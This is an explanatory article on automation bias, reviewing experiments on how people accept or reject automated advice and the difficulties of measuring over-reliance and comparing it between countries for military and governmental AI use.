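# Automation bias across countries and its implications for military and governmental AI use

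## What automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. It arises when people use decision support systems, software that recommends an action or judgement for a human to accept or reject. An air-defence crew may use such software to tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones, and a benefits office may use it to identify doubtful claims. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists policing, immigration, social welfare and the armed forces among the fields where the spread of AI tools has made the problem grow. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, adds health care and law.

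Rules on military and governmental AI often rely on a human decision-maker as the safeguard against faulty software. How well this works depends on that person's ability to spot a wrong recommendation and willingness to reject it. If soldiers or officials in one country spot and reject wrong recommendations less often than those elsewhere, the same rule on human oversight provides less protection there. There is little direct evidence on whether such a difference exists, and the relevant studies use one name for several different things they measure.

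### Two errors and an opposite

People make a commission error when they act on a wrong automated recommendation. For example, an air-defence operator might fire at an aircraft that the software has labelled hostile, although its course and radio signal indicate that it is friendly. People make an omission error when they fail to act because the automation gave no alert. For example, a benefits officer might approve a claim with an obvious mistake in the declared income because the software did not flag it.

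Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which a person rejects an algorithm's advice even though it is known to be better than the alternative. It typically starts when the person sees the system make a mistake, according to research summarised in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). For example, a benefits officer who has seen the software misjudge one family may go back to her own estimates, even though she knows they are wrong more often. Both tendencies can occur in the same office, or in the same officer at different times.

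Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The air-defence operator relies on the software appropriately if he accepts its correct labels and overrules the one that marks an airliner as a missile. A low acceptance rate is not good in itself, because an official who rejects every recommendation avoids commission errors but also rejects all the good advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an article on decision support in settings such as defence, traces both accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice to badly calibrated trust.

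### Complacency, trust and justified deference

Complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system. A radar operator who checks the raw display less and less during a night shift has become complacent, even if the software makes no errors that night. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that both experts and novices show it, and that simple practice does not remove it.

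Automation bias can occur even when people have only one task, although many researchers once assumed it required competing tasks. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and found the bias in single tasks as well, typically where people had to diagnose something and checking the automation's answer was laborious. An official working on one file without interruptions could therefore still be affected. The review also gives a reason for caution about the whole literature, since few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a group that worked without the aid.

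Trust is a stated or felt attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what people do with the system's advice. A person's reliance can contradict their stated trust within an hour, as happened in a simulator trial described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The experimenters reminded pilots of five indicators of an engine fire besides the alert system's message, then had them fly a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco. During the flight the system displayed a false engine-fire message, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

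Justified deference, meaning deference to a system that is usually right, is harder to separate from automation bias. If software classifies radar tracks correctly far more often than any operator can, and the crew does not have time to check a track by hand, following the software is reasonable even though it will sometimes be wrong. Accepting an error therefore does not prove bias on its own. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an operator shows automation bias only if someone trained for the job could, with proper effort, have recognised information against the recommendation. A pilot who follows a navigation prompt despite visible discrepancies on the instruments meets that condition. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, which shifts much of the blame from the operator to whoever set that workload.

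### The simulated-flight experiment

Researchers usually trace the concept, which arose from problems in the cockpit, to a 1996 chapter by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In an earlier simulator study, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, Mosier and other researchers gave pilots a checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Among pilots with an automated checklist, 75% followed the advice, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one. People also overlook things without computers, however, so omission errors in particular might be ordinary inattention.

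Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by comparing people with and without an aid in the same simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail, since its error rates match those that Aviation Today took from the published article. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events in all.

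Half of the students had only the instruments, and the other half also had a monitoring aid, an on-screen panel that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this second group that the aid could fail, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid was right about 88 events, failed to announce six and was wrong about six, so anyone who trusted the instruments over the panel could have avoided every error.

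| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

In the first row, students with the aid missed many times more events than students without it, even though both groups faced identical events and had identical instruments. Commission errors, in which participants followed the aid's wrong directives, were even more common. Only one aided participant followed none of the six wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

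According to the abstract of the 1999 article, the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones, and they did on the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, however, Skitka's report to NASA puts the aided group ahead by five correct responses, as the last row shows. An agency that judged this aid by its total score would buy it, and its staff would start making a kind of error they had hardly made before. Depending on which events are missed, five extra correct responses in a hundred may be enough to justify those errors in routine paperwork, and far too few if following a single wrong directive means firing on an airliner.

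### Overtrust or a mental shortcut

The students followed a panel they knew to be fallible, even though accurate gauges were a few centimetres away. Jovchevski and colleagues group the empirical studies under two explanations for this kind of behaviour. One is that people save mental effort by treating the prompt as a substitute for looking, or by taking silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The other is that people overtrust the machine, believing it to be more capable than it is.

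Skitka's figures give some support to each explanation. The aided students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was really 94%, so as a group they don't appear to have overtrusted it. But students made more commission errors if they believed that following the aid made them more accurate (a correlation of 0.59) or felt that it made them less responsible (0.66). They filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

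The disagreement matters to Jovchevski and colleagues because they assign a different fault to each kind of conduct. In what they call weak automation bias, a person never looks at the contrary evidence, which they class as negligence. Their example comes from *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with the help of software. Wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% in the simpler scenarios, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed it. In strong automation bias, a person sees the contrary evidence but follows the machine anyway, which they regard as surrendering the judgement the person was there to exercise.

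It is less certain whether strong automation bias occurs often. Jovchevski and colleagues rely mainly on a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. The change improved the result 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times. The experiment did not control for confidence, however, so some experts may have felt unsure and sensibly deferred to a good system. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is well calibrated depends on how the system performs, whatever the user feels. They give the example of a loan officer, unsure of his own view, who accepts a high-risk score for an applicant with irregular income although he knows that the system's data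 contain few people like her. Their reply is convincing for the loan officer, who has a specific reason to doubt the score, but less so for the pathologists, because no one knows what reasons they had.

Better evidence comes from a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also cite. Participants first used a partner's record to judge whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from an expert.

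The two explanations lead to different expectations about how countries will compare. If overtrust drives the errors, they should vary with national attitudes towards technology. If people are mainly saving effort, the errors should depend more on workload and how much work checking takes, which can differ between offices in the same ministry.

### Why a better system can let more errors through

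The number of wrong recommendations that people accept depends on how often the software is wrong and how often its users fail to notice. Better software makes fewer errors, but its users tend to miss a larger share of them. Each check takes the same effort but finds a mistake less often, so people check less. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an article on medical software, clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when their shift is nearly over.

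Invented figures can illustrate how more mistakes can go uncaught when software becomes more accurate. A benefits office processes 1,000 claims with software that is wrong on 100 of them. The officials distrust it, check nearly everything and catch 80 mistakes, so 20 get through. A new version is wrong on only 50 claims, but the officials relax and catch 15, so 35 get through. This effect is limited, because software that is wrong on ten claims in 1,000 can't let through more than ten mistakes, however careless its users become. But at any level of accuracy, the remaining mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed.

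Skitka's data fit this. Aided students who estimated that more of the directives were wrong also followed fewer of the wrong ones (a correlation of −0.44). The text of her report states the opposite, that those who thought the aid most reliable erred least, but the figures in its table do not support that. The figures also do not show what caused what, since a student who kept checking the gauges would both avoid errors and notice more of the aid's failures.

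### What "it varies between countries" can mean

Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to three sources: users, technical design and organisations. A claim that automation bias differs between countries could therefore mean that their users differ, that their systems are designed differently, or that their organisations differ.

One way automation bias could vary between countries is that the people themselves differ. Given the same software, task and rules, citizens of one country would accept more wrong recommendations than citizens of another, perhaps because they know less about AI or have more confidence in it. Testing this requires holding everything but the people constant, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn attempted with an aircraft-identification task in nine countries.

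Organisations also differ. Training, doctrine and the penalties for a wrong decision shape what operators do with a recommendation, whatever they privately think of it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom preferred to use risk-assessment software even though they did not consider it particularly reliable, because it lowered the professional risk of their decisions. Organisations within the same country can differ in this way too. Kahn and colleagues found that the US Army relied more on the machine in handling its Patriot missile system, while the US Navy relied more on human judgment in handling its AEGIS combat system. A figure for "American" reliance taken from either service would therefore be inaccurate for the other.

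The last is that the systems and tasks differ. One country's benefits office may have software that is right 95% of the time and lists its reasons, while another's has software that is right 85% of the time and displays only a score. Even if the two offices swapped officials, they would still accept different numbers of errors. The country with the more accurate software might even look more credulous. Time matters too, since an official with ten minutes to read a claimant's documents has a chance to check the software's answer, while an air-defence crew with seconds to decide does not. Records from real offices and operations combine the effects of all these differences, so a gap between two countries in how often officials overrule their software is not enough evidence that their people differ.

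## How over-reliance is measured

Researchers separate the effect of people from the effects of software and rules by running experiments in which everyone gets the same cases and the same advice. They record each person's answer before showing the advice, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the advice changed that answer or only matched it.

### First answer, advice, final answer

Suppose an analyst has to decide whether a vehicle in a satellite photograph is a lorry or a missile launcher. The experiment has four steps:

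1. The analyst studies the photograph alone and answers "lorry".
2. The software displays its advice, "launcher".
3. The analyst gives a final answer, either keeping the old one or taking the software's.
4. The researchers compare both answers and the advice with the truth, which they knew from the start because they chose photographs of identified vehicles.

Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. They developed it to study how people take advice from other people, and it is now the usual design for studying advice from AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice, and 20 tested novices, so most published figures come from members of the public at a computer rather than trained soldiers or officials.

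The analyst's first answer can either match the advice or conflict with it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, set aside the cases in which the two match. When there are only two possible answers, this leaves four outcomes:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct reliance on the AI | a |
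| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance | b |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance | c |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Over-reliance, a commission error | d |

The measures are fractions built from these four counts:

| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | How often people change their answer when the advice conflicts with it |
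| Relative AI reliance | a / (a + b) | How often people accept right advice that corrects their mistake |
| Relative self-reliance | c / (c + d) | How often people hold on to a right answer against wrong advice |
| Commission-error rate | d / (c + d) | How often wrong advice talks people out of a right answer |

When a task has two possible answers, the commission-error rate equals 1 minus relative self-reliance. This doesn't hold exactly with three or more, because a person can switch from a right answer to a wrong one that the software never suggested.

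Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The software was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the reviews so that its advice was right on half of them. Participants who saw only the advice had a relative AI reliance of 30%, meaning they rejected right advice that would have corrected them 70% of the time. Their relative self-reliance was 72%, so they gave up a right answer after wrong advice 28% of the time. Measuring only automation bias would have missed the larger problem, that people ignored good advice.

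For other participants, the software also highlighted the words behind its verdict. Their relative AI reliance rose to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and their relative self-reliance hardly changed. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more willing to accept correct advice than explanations that only pointed to features of the case did. However, people given examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who got no explanation.

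A single combined score can hide whether people have become better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A ministry looking only at the combined score might buy the explanations to stop its staff accepting errors, although the study found no such benefit.

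### The same switching rate with different errors

The switching rate is the easiest measure to collect, because researchers can calculate it without knowing which answers are correct. For the same reason, it cannot show whether people switched when they should have. In an invented example, two groups of analysts each review 100 photographs on which the software disagrees with their first answer. The software is right on 50 and the analysts on the other 50.

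| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right (of 50) | 35 | 20 |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong (of 50) | 5 | 20 |
| Switching rate | 40% | 40% |
| Relative AI reliance | 70% | 40% |
| Commission-error rate | 10% | 40% |
| Right final answers (of 100) | 80 | 50 |

Group B makes four times as many commission errors as group A, even though the two groups have the same switching rate. Group B's analysts are as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice, so they end up with 50 right answers, the same number as before they saw the advice. If the groups came from two different countries, reporting only the switching rate would make them look equally reliant on the software and hide the difference that matters.

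The choice of denominator can also create or remove differences. If a researcher divides the commission errors by all 100 cases instead of the 50 in which the advice was wrong, both rates halve, group A's from 10% to 5% and group B's from 40% to 20%, because half the advice was wrong. If the software had been wrong in only one case in ten, the same behaviour would have given group B a rate of 4%. Dividing by all cases could therefore make two countries appear to differ in automation bias only because they were tested with software of different quality.

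Including cases in which the advice matches the analyst's first answer also distorts the figures. Suppose each group sees another 100 photographs on which analyst and software agree, 70 times on the right answer and 30 times on the wrong one, and every analyst keeps the answer. The switching rate falls from 40% to 20%, although nobody has become more sceptical. If the researcher also counts the 30 shared mistakes as wrong advice followed, group A's commission-error rate rises from 10% to 44% (35 of 80). The software's agreement may have stopped someone from taking a second look, but the analysts made those mistakes before they saw the advice, so the researcher can't attribute the mistakes to it. The problem grows when groups differ in skill, because skilled people agree with good software more often and so have fewer occasions to switch.

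### Advice on numbers

Officials and officers often estimate a quantity instead of choosing between answers. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a planner first estimates that a convoy has 40 vehicles, the software estimates 60, and the planner settles on 55, the weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the planner ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the planner adopted it completely.

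Like the switching rate, this measure does not take the correct answer into account. The planner did well to move so far if the convoy had 58 vehicles, but should have stayed near his own figure if it had 42. To detect over-reliance, a researcher has to compare the weights people give to good and bad advice. The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it divides by zero, and it can produce absurd values when the two are nearly equal. A planner who starts at 40, sees advice of 41 and ends at 45 has a weight of 5, and a few such cases can distort a group's average.

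### How much reliance is warranted

To call reliance excessive, researchers need a standard for how much is warranted. Schemmer and colleagues point out that this standard depends on the kind of errors the software makes. If the errors are random and nothing in a case indicates them, people should always follow software that is more accurate than they are on average, and never follow software that is less accurate. Judging case by case only makes sense when the errors follow a pattern that a person can recognise.

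Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a calculation. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own, which is the switching rate calculated without the cases of agreement. They then compare the person's score, B, with three scores of an imaginary perfectly rational decision-maker:

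- The baseline, R₀, is the score from always following the human or always following the AI, whichever is better overall.
- The benchmark, R, is the score from choosing between the human's answer and the AI's on each case, making the best possible use of the evidence.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

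The gap between the person's score and the benchmark then splits into two losses, each expressed as a share of what a perfect combination of human and AI could add (R − R₀):

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Both losses can be calculated for the two groups of analysts. Each right answer on the 100 disputed photographs scores one point. Assuming that each photograph contains enough evidence for a perfect reasoner to answer correctly, the baseline is 50 and the benchmark is 100. Both groups followed the software 40 times. A perfect reasoner limited to 40 switches would follow the software only when it was right and keep the first answer on the other 60 photographs, getting 50 of those right, for a score of 90. Both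 groups therefore have a reliance loss of 20%. Group A scored 80 and Group B scored 50, so their discrimination losses are 20% and 80% respectively.

By this standard neither group over-relies. The perfect reasoner would follow the software on 50 of the photographs, and both groups followed it on only 40. Group B still accepted wrong advice 20 times, because its analysts could not tell good advice from bad. If their commander told them to be more sceptical, their score would not change, because they would accept fewer right recommendations as well as fewer wrong ones. They need better training in reading photographs, or software that helps them see when it is likely to be wrong. A high commission-error rate in one country could likewise mean either that its people trust the machine too much or that they have trouble recognising its mistakes.

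Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalyzed data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on it. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little, and nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

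In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that following it blindly beat almost everything the participants did. A perfect reasoner who used both the AI's and the humans' judgments would do only slightly better than one who used the AI's alone. Tasks like this are of little use for studying whether people catch an AI's errors, because people can add very little to what the AI provides.

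The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with written documents, because researchers can't tell from the data how often the AI is right on cases of that kind. If they let the imaginary reasoner choose whichever answer turned out to be right, they give it knowledge nobody could have. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting figure as an upper limit and obtain a lower one by grouping similar cases. Their conclusions about the three experiments they reanalysed held under both methods. Someone must also decide what each outcome is worth. One point for every right answer may suit hotel reviews, but an air force would have to penalise a strike on an airliner far more than a missed drone, and two countries might choose different penalties.

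### Faces with invented guidance

Some recent experiments don't ask participants for their own answer before showing them advice, which makes the main results harder to interpret. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), some of them from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were photographs of real people or images made by AI. Each face came with guidance, which some participants were told came from an AI and others were told came from humans. The researchers had invented all of the guidance, and it was right for exactly half the faces.

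Participants with AI-labelled guidance gave answers that matched it, on average, on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. The averages were similar for those who believed the guidance came from humans, at 30.2 and 16.7. Pearson and colleagues infer that people used the guidance strategically, following it more when it was useful.

The figures don't establish that. In an earlier study without any guidance, people classified such faces correctly 67% of the time. Someone that accurate who never read the guidance would still match it on about 27 of the 40 faces where it was right and about 13 of the 40 where it was wrong, a gap slightly larger than the one Pearson and colleagues observed. More plausibly, the AI-labelled guidance corrected roughly four answers and made five others wrong, which fits the finding that overall accuracy was no better than in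 the earlier study.

The same arithmetic shows how far agreement can overstate over-reliance. Participants matched the wrong AI guidance 45% of the time. But if they would have classified about 27 of those 40 faces (67%) correctly on their own, and the guidance reduced that number by about five, the commission-error rate was about a fifth. This is an estimate, since the 67% came from different people.

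People also misjudged how much they had relied on the guidance. Participants who said they had always used it matched it on about 50 of the 80 faces, compared with about 44 for those who said they had ignored it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire on trust is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment, and comparing countries adds problems of sampling and translation.

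Among participants whose guidance was labelled as coming from AI, those with more favourable views of AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. The experimenters found no such relationship among participants who thought humans had written the guidance.

### Three in four wrong answers followed

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think at first that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

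Participants could consult a chatbot next to each question as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions determined whether it gave the right answer or confidently defended the tempting wrong one, so it matters little that it ran on GPT-4o, already an old model by then. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly the remaining 7.1% of the time.

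This figure is not a commission-error rate, because Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before they consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, so many who adopted its tempting error would probably have made it anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% when the available chatbot was faulty is a better indication of the harm. It means people missed about three in ten of the answers they would otherwise have got right. Since they opened the chatbot for only about half the questions, the loss among those who did was larger, perhaps six in ten if they were as able as those who did not. When the chatbot was accurate, people got 71.0% of answers right.

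In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. They followed wrong advice in 72.3% of cases, compared with 74.6% for people with unlimited time, and right advice in 67.4% of cases, compared with 80.3%. The drop was larger for right advice, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

A pooled analysis of all three experiments complicates this result. Its figures imply that people under the time limit adopted about 80% of the wrong answers they received, and rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases. Shaw and Nave's statistical model of the pooled data associates time pressure with more surrender to the chatbot, though the range of uncertainty barely excludes no effect. The two analyses may differ partly because they treat unanswered questions differently. Both are compatible with time pressure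 mainly reducing people's ability to work out the answer themselves. When people had no chatbot, their accuracy was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% without it. An air-defence crew with seconds to decide could have the same difficulty, but puzzles on a screen are weak evidence of how trained operators behave.

Money and feedback had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after every question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still adopted more than half of the wrong answers.

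In this study and those by Pearson and colleagues and Schemmer and colleagues, the advice was wrong about half the time. Few agencies would buy software that unreliable. People tend to check more reliable software less, so over-reliance rates measured in these experiments can't be assumed to apply in an office.

Asking participants for their own answer first would have made the results of Pearson and colleagues and of Shaw and Nave easier to interpret, but it can also change how people behave. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively can reduce over-reliance but also make people disregard correct advice more often. An experiment that withholds the advice until people have answered may therefore underestimate how often they accept errors in an office where the recommendation is on the screen from the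 start. However, the evidence is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues, whose data Guo and colleagues reanalysed, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who made their own prediction first and those who saw the algorithm's prediction immediately. Comparisons between countries are safest if participants everywhere see the advice at the same stage.

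### Errors of silence

Comparing people's answers before and after advice can't measure omission errors, because these occur when the software gives no advice to accept or reject. Asking for a first answer would also ruin the test by telling people that there is something to judge. A radar operator who is asked about a particular blip will look at it, whether or not the software has marked it.

Measuring omission errors requires a monitoring task and an unaided comparison group, as in Skitka's simulated flights. When the aid fails to report some events, the omission-error rate is the share of those events that people also miss. Subtracting the unaided group's rate for the same events removes errors caused by ordinary inattention. Skitka's students missed 41% with the aid and 3% without it, so the aid accounts for about 38 percentage points.

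In these experiments, silent failures have to be rare, or participants will stop relying on the alerts, so each person contributes only a few useful observations. Skitka's students each encountered only six silent failures. Detecting a modest difference between two countries would therefore take a large number of participants in both.

### Override rates from real offices

Government agencies and armed forces rarely run experiments on their own staff, but their software may log how often people reject its recommendations. This override rate is hard to interpret without the system's error rate, because the same override rate can occur when staff reject too much good advice or when they accept too many errors. For example, two immigration offices might each override 100 of 1,000 recommendations. If the software was wrong 20 times in the first office, at least 80 of the overrides there rejected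 good advice. If it was wrong 200 times in the second, officials there accepted at least 100 errors.

Even if an agency knows the software's error rate, it can only set limits on how many errors its officials caught. If they overrode 100 recommendations when 20 were wrong, they may have caught all 20 errors or none of them. To calculate a commission-error rate, the agency would have to check each decision against the truth, and it often can't. When officials refuse a visa, the agency never learns whether the applicant would have gone home on time, and after a missile destroys a vehicle, nobody may be able to inspect it. The log also records an acceptance the same way whether the official relied on the software or had already reached the same conclusion.

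An agency could better estimate over-reliance by having experienced staff judge a random sample of its files without seeing the recommendation. It could also add files with known errors to the normal workload and count how many its officials catch, as long as it corrects any missed errors before they affect a real applicant.

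## What makes two countries comparable

Two agencies in different countries can plant known errors in their files to learn whose officials miss more. Researchers can attribute the difference to the country only if everything else that affects error rates is the same in both places.

### Task, advice and incentives

A harder task can produce more commission errors even when people in both countries treat advice the same way. In an invented example, analysts identify vehicles in 100 photographs. They never give up an answer they know, but they give up a guess half the time when software contradicts it. In country A, they know the answer for 60 photographs and guess the other 40, getting 20 of those right. If the software gave wrong advice on all 80 right answers, they would give up 10 of them, or 12.5%. In country B, they know only 20 and guess 80, getting 40 of those right. If the software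 gave wrong advice on all 60 right answers, they would give up 20 of them, or 33%. Country B's analysts would look far more prone to automation bias only because they know less about vehicles.

Guessing is a problem in the main experiment on this subject. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Researchers can reduce the problem by training everyone to the same unaided accuracy before showing any advice.

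The advice also has to be equally accurate in every country and wrong on the same cases, because some mistakes are easier to spot than others. How the researchers describe the software matters too. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers about 1.7 percentage points more often when the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training" than when it was still being tested. A translation that weakens "extensive" could therefore create a small difference between countries. Researchers usually guard against this with back-translation, in which a second translator translates the text back and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches changes of meaning more reliably than changes of emphasis.

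The same payment is a stronger incentive in countries where it buys more. Shaw and Nave paid people 20 cents for each right answer, and combining this payment with feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected. Researchers comparing countries could instead set the payment as a share of the local hourly wage. They would also have to give everyone the same assurance of anonymity, because a soldier who expects his commander to see the results has a stronger reason to be careful than any payment could give him.

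### Who takes part, and when

Samples can differ between countries even within one study. Horowitz and Kahn's samples were representative of adults in seven countries but only of urban adults in China and Russia. One polling firm ran the survey in the United States and Russia, and another ran it in the other seven countries. A difference between Americans and Japanese could therefore come partly from differences in how the two firms recruit people.

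Online panels add further differences. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, surveyed Chinese and American adults in two waves between November 2024 and April 2025, using a different online panel in each country. In the first wave, the Chinese participants were on average 31 years old and the Americans 38. The Chinese rated the importance of generative AI in their daily lives at 5.58 and the Americans at 2.94. In the second wave, with new participants, the ratings were 5.77 and 4.87. The gap between the two American samples was therefore larger than the gap between the Chinese and American samples in the second wave. Americans as a whole can hardly have changed so much within six months, so the gap more likely comes from a different mix of participants or a change in how the researchers asked the question.

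Researchers who want to know whether culture affects reliance on AI also have to compare people with similar prior exposure to it. A defence ministry choosing safeguards for its own operators needs to know how they behave with the experience they have. Horowitz and Kahn measured exposure with an index of AI background, which combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their data, switching first rises with AI background and then falls. Two countries with the same average AI background could therefore have different switching rates if one had many novices and experts and the other had mostly people in between.

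Exposure also changes quickly, so fieldwork has to take place at the same time in every country. *Who lets AI take over?* surveyed attitudes in 35 countries within five weeks in the summer of 2023, so its countries are comparable in this respect. But a reader who compared one of its figures with another country's figure from 2025 could mistake the effect of two years of chatbot use for a national trait.

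### The same answer with different meanings

Researchers often try to explain national differences in behaviour with questionnaires, for example on trust in AI. Comparing the scores requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers whichever country they live in, apart from random error. A simple model of one person's answer to one question is:

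answer = intercept + loading × attitude + random error

The loading is how much the answer rises as the attitude becomes stronger, and the intercept is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is at the zero point of the scale. Researchers test invariance in steps:

1. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every country.
2. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how strongly trust is related to other things, such as use of AI.
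3. Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal as well, so researchers can compare countries' averages.

*Latent Congruence Model to Investigate Similarity and Accuracy in Family Members' Perception* contains a clear failure of the third step. German and Italian families answered nine questions about support between mothers and children. Eight worked the same way in both countries. On the ninth, about offering to have a conversation, the intercept for children's reports of the support they had received was 3.37 in Germany and 4.09 in Italy. An Italian child would therefore score about 0.7 points higher on that question than a German child who had received the same support. Averaging all nine questions would shrink this false difference to 0.08 points.

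Invariance can fail within one country too. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of post-traumatic stress in soldiers before and after traumatic events in Afghanistan or Iraq. The soldiers used the answer categories differently afterwards, so it was virtually impossible to compare their scores from before and after. If deployment can change how soldiers answer a questionnaire, soldiers and civilians may also differ in how they interpret questions about trusting a machine.

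Scalar invariance often fails in surveys of many countries, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Welzel and colleagues consider the problem overstated, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that its effects can be hard to tell from real differences between countries (both cited in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma, 2026). Yang and Ma reanalysed a survey of trust in scientists in 68 countries and regions, in which scalar invariance did not hold. After they adjusted the scores statistically, 62 of the 68 changed rank, by a median of three places and at most 15. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.97, so the broad order hardly changed.

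Most of that movement came from dropping two of the four parts of the questionnaire, which Yang and Ma could not adjust successfully. That alone changed 62 ranks, and adjusting the remaining two parts then moved countries by a median of one place. Surveys like this can probably identify countries with very high or very low trust, but they can't establish that the country in 20th place trusts scientists more than the one in 23rd.

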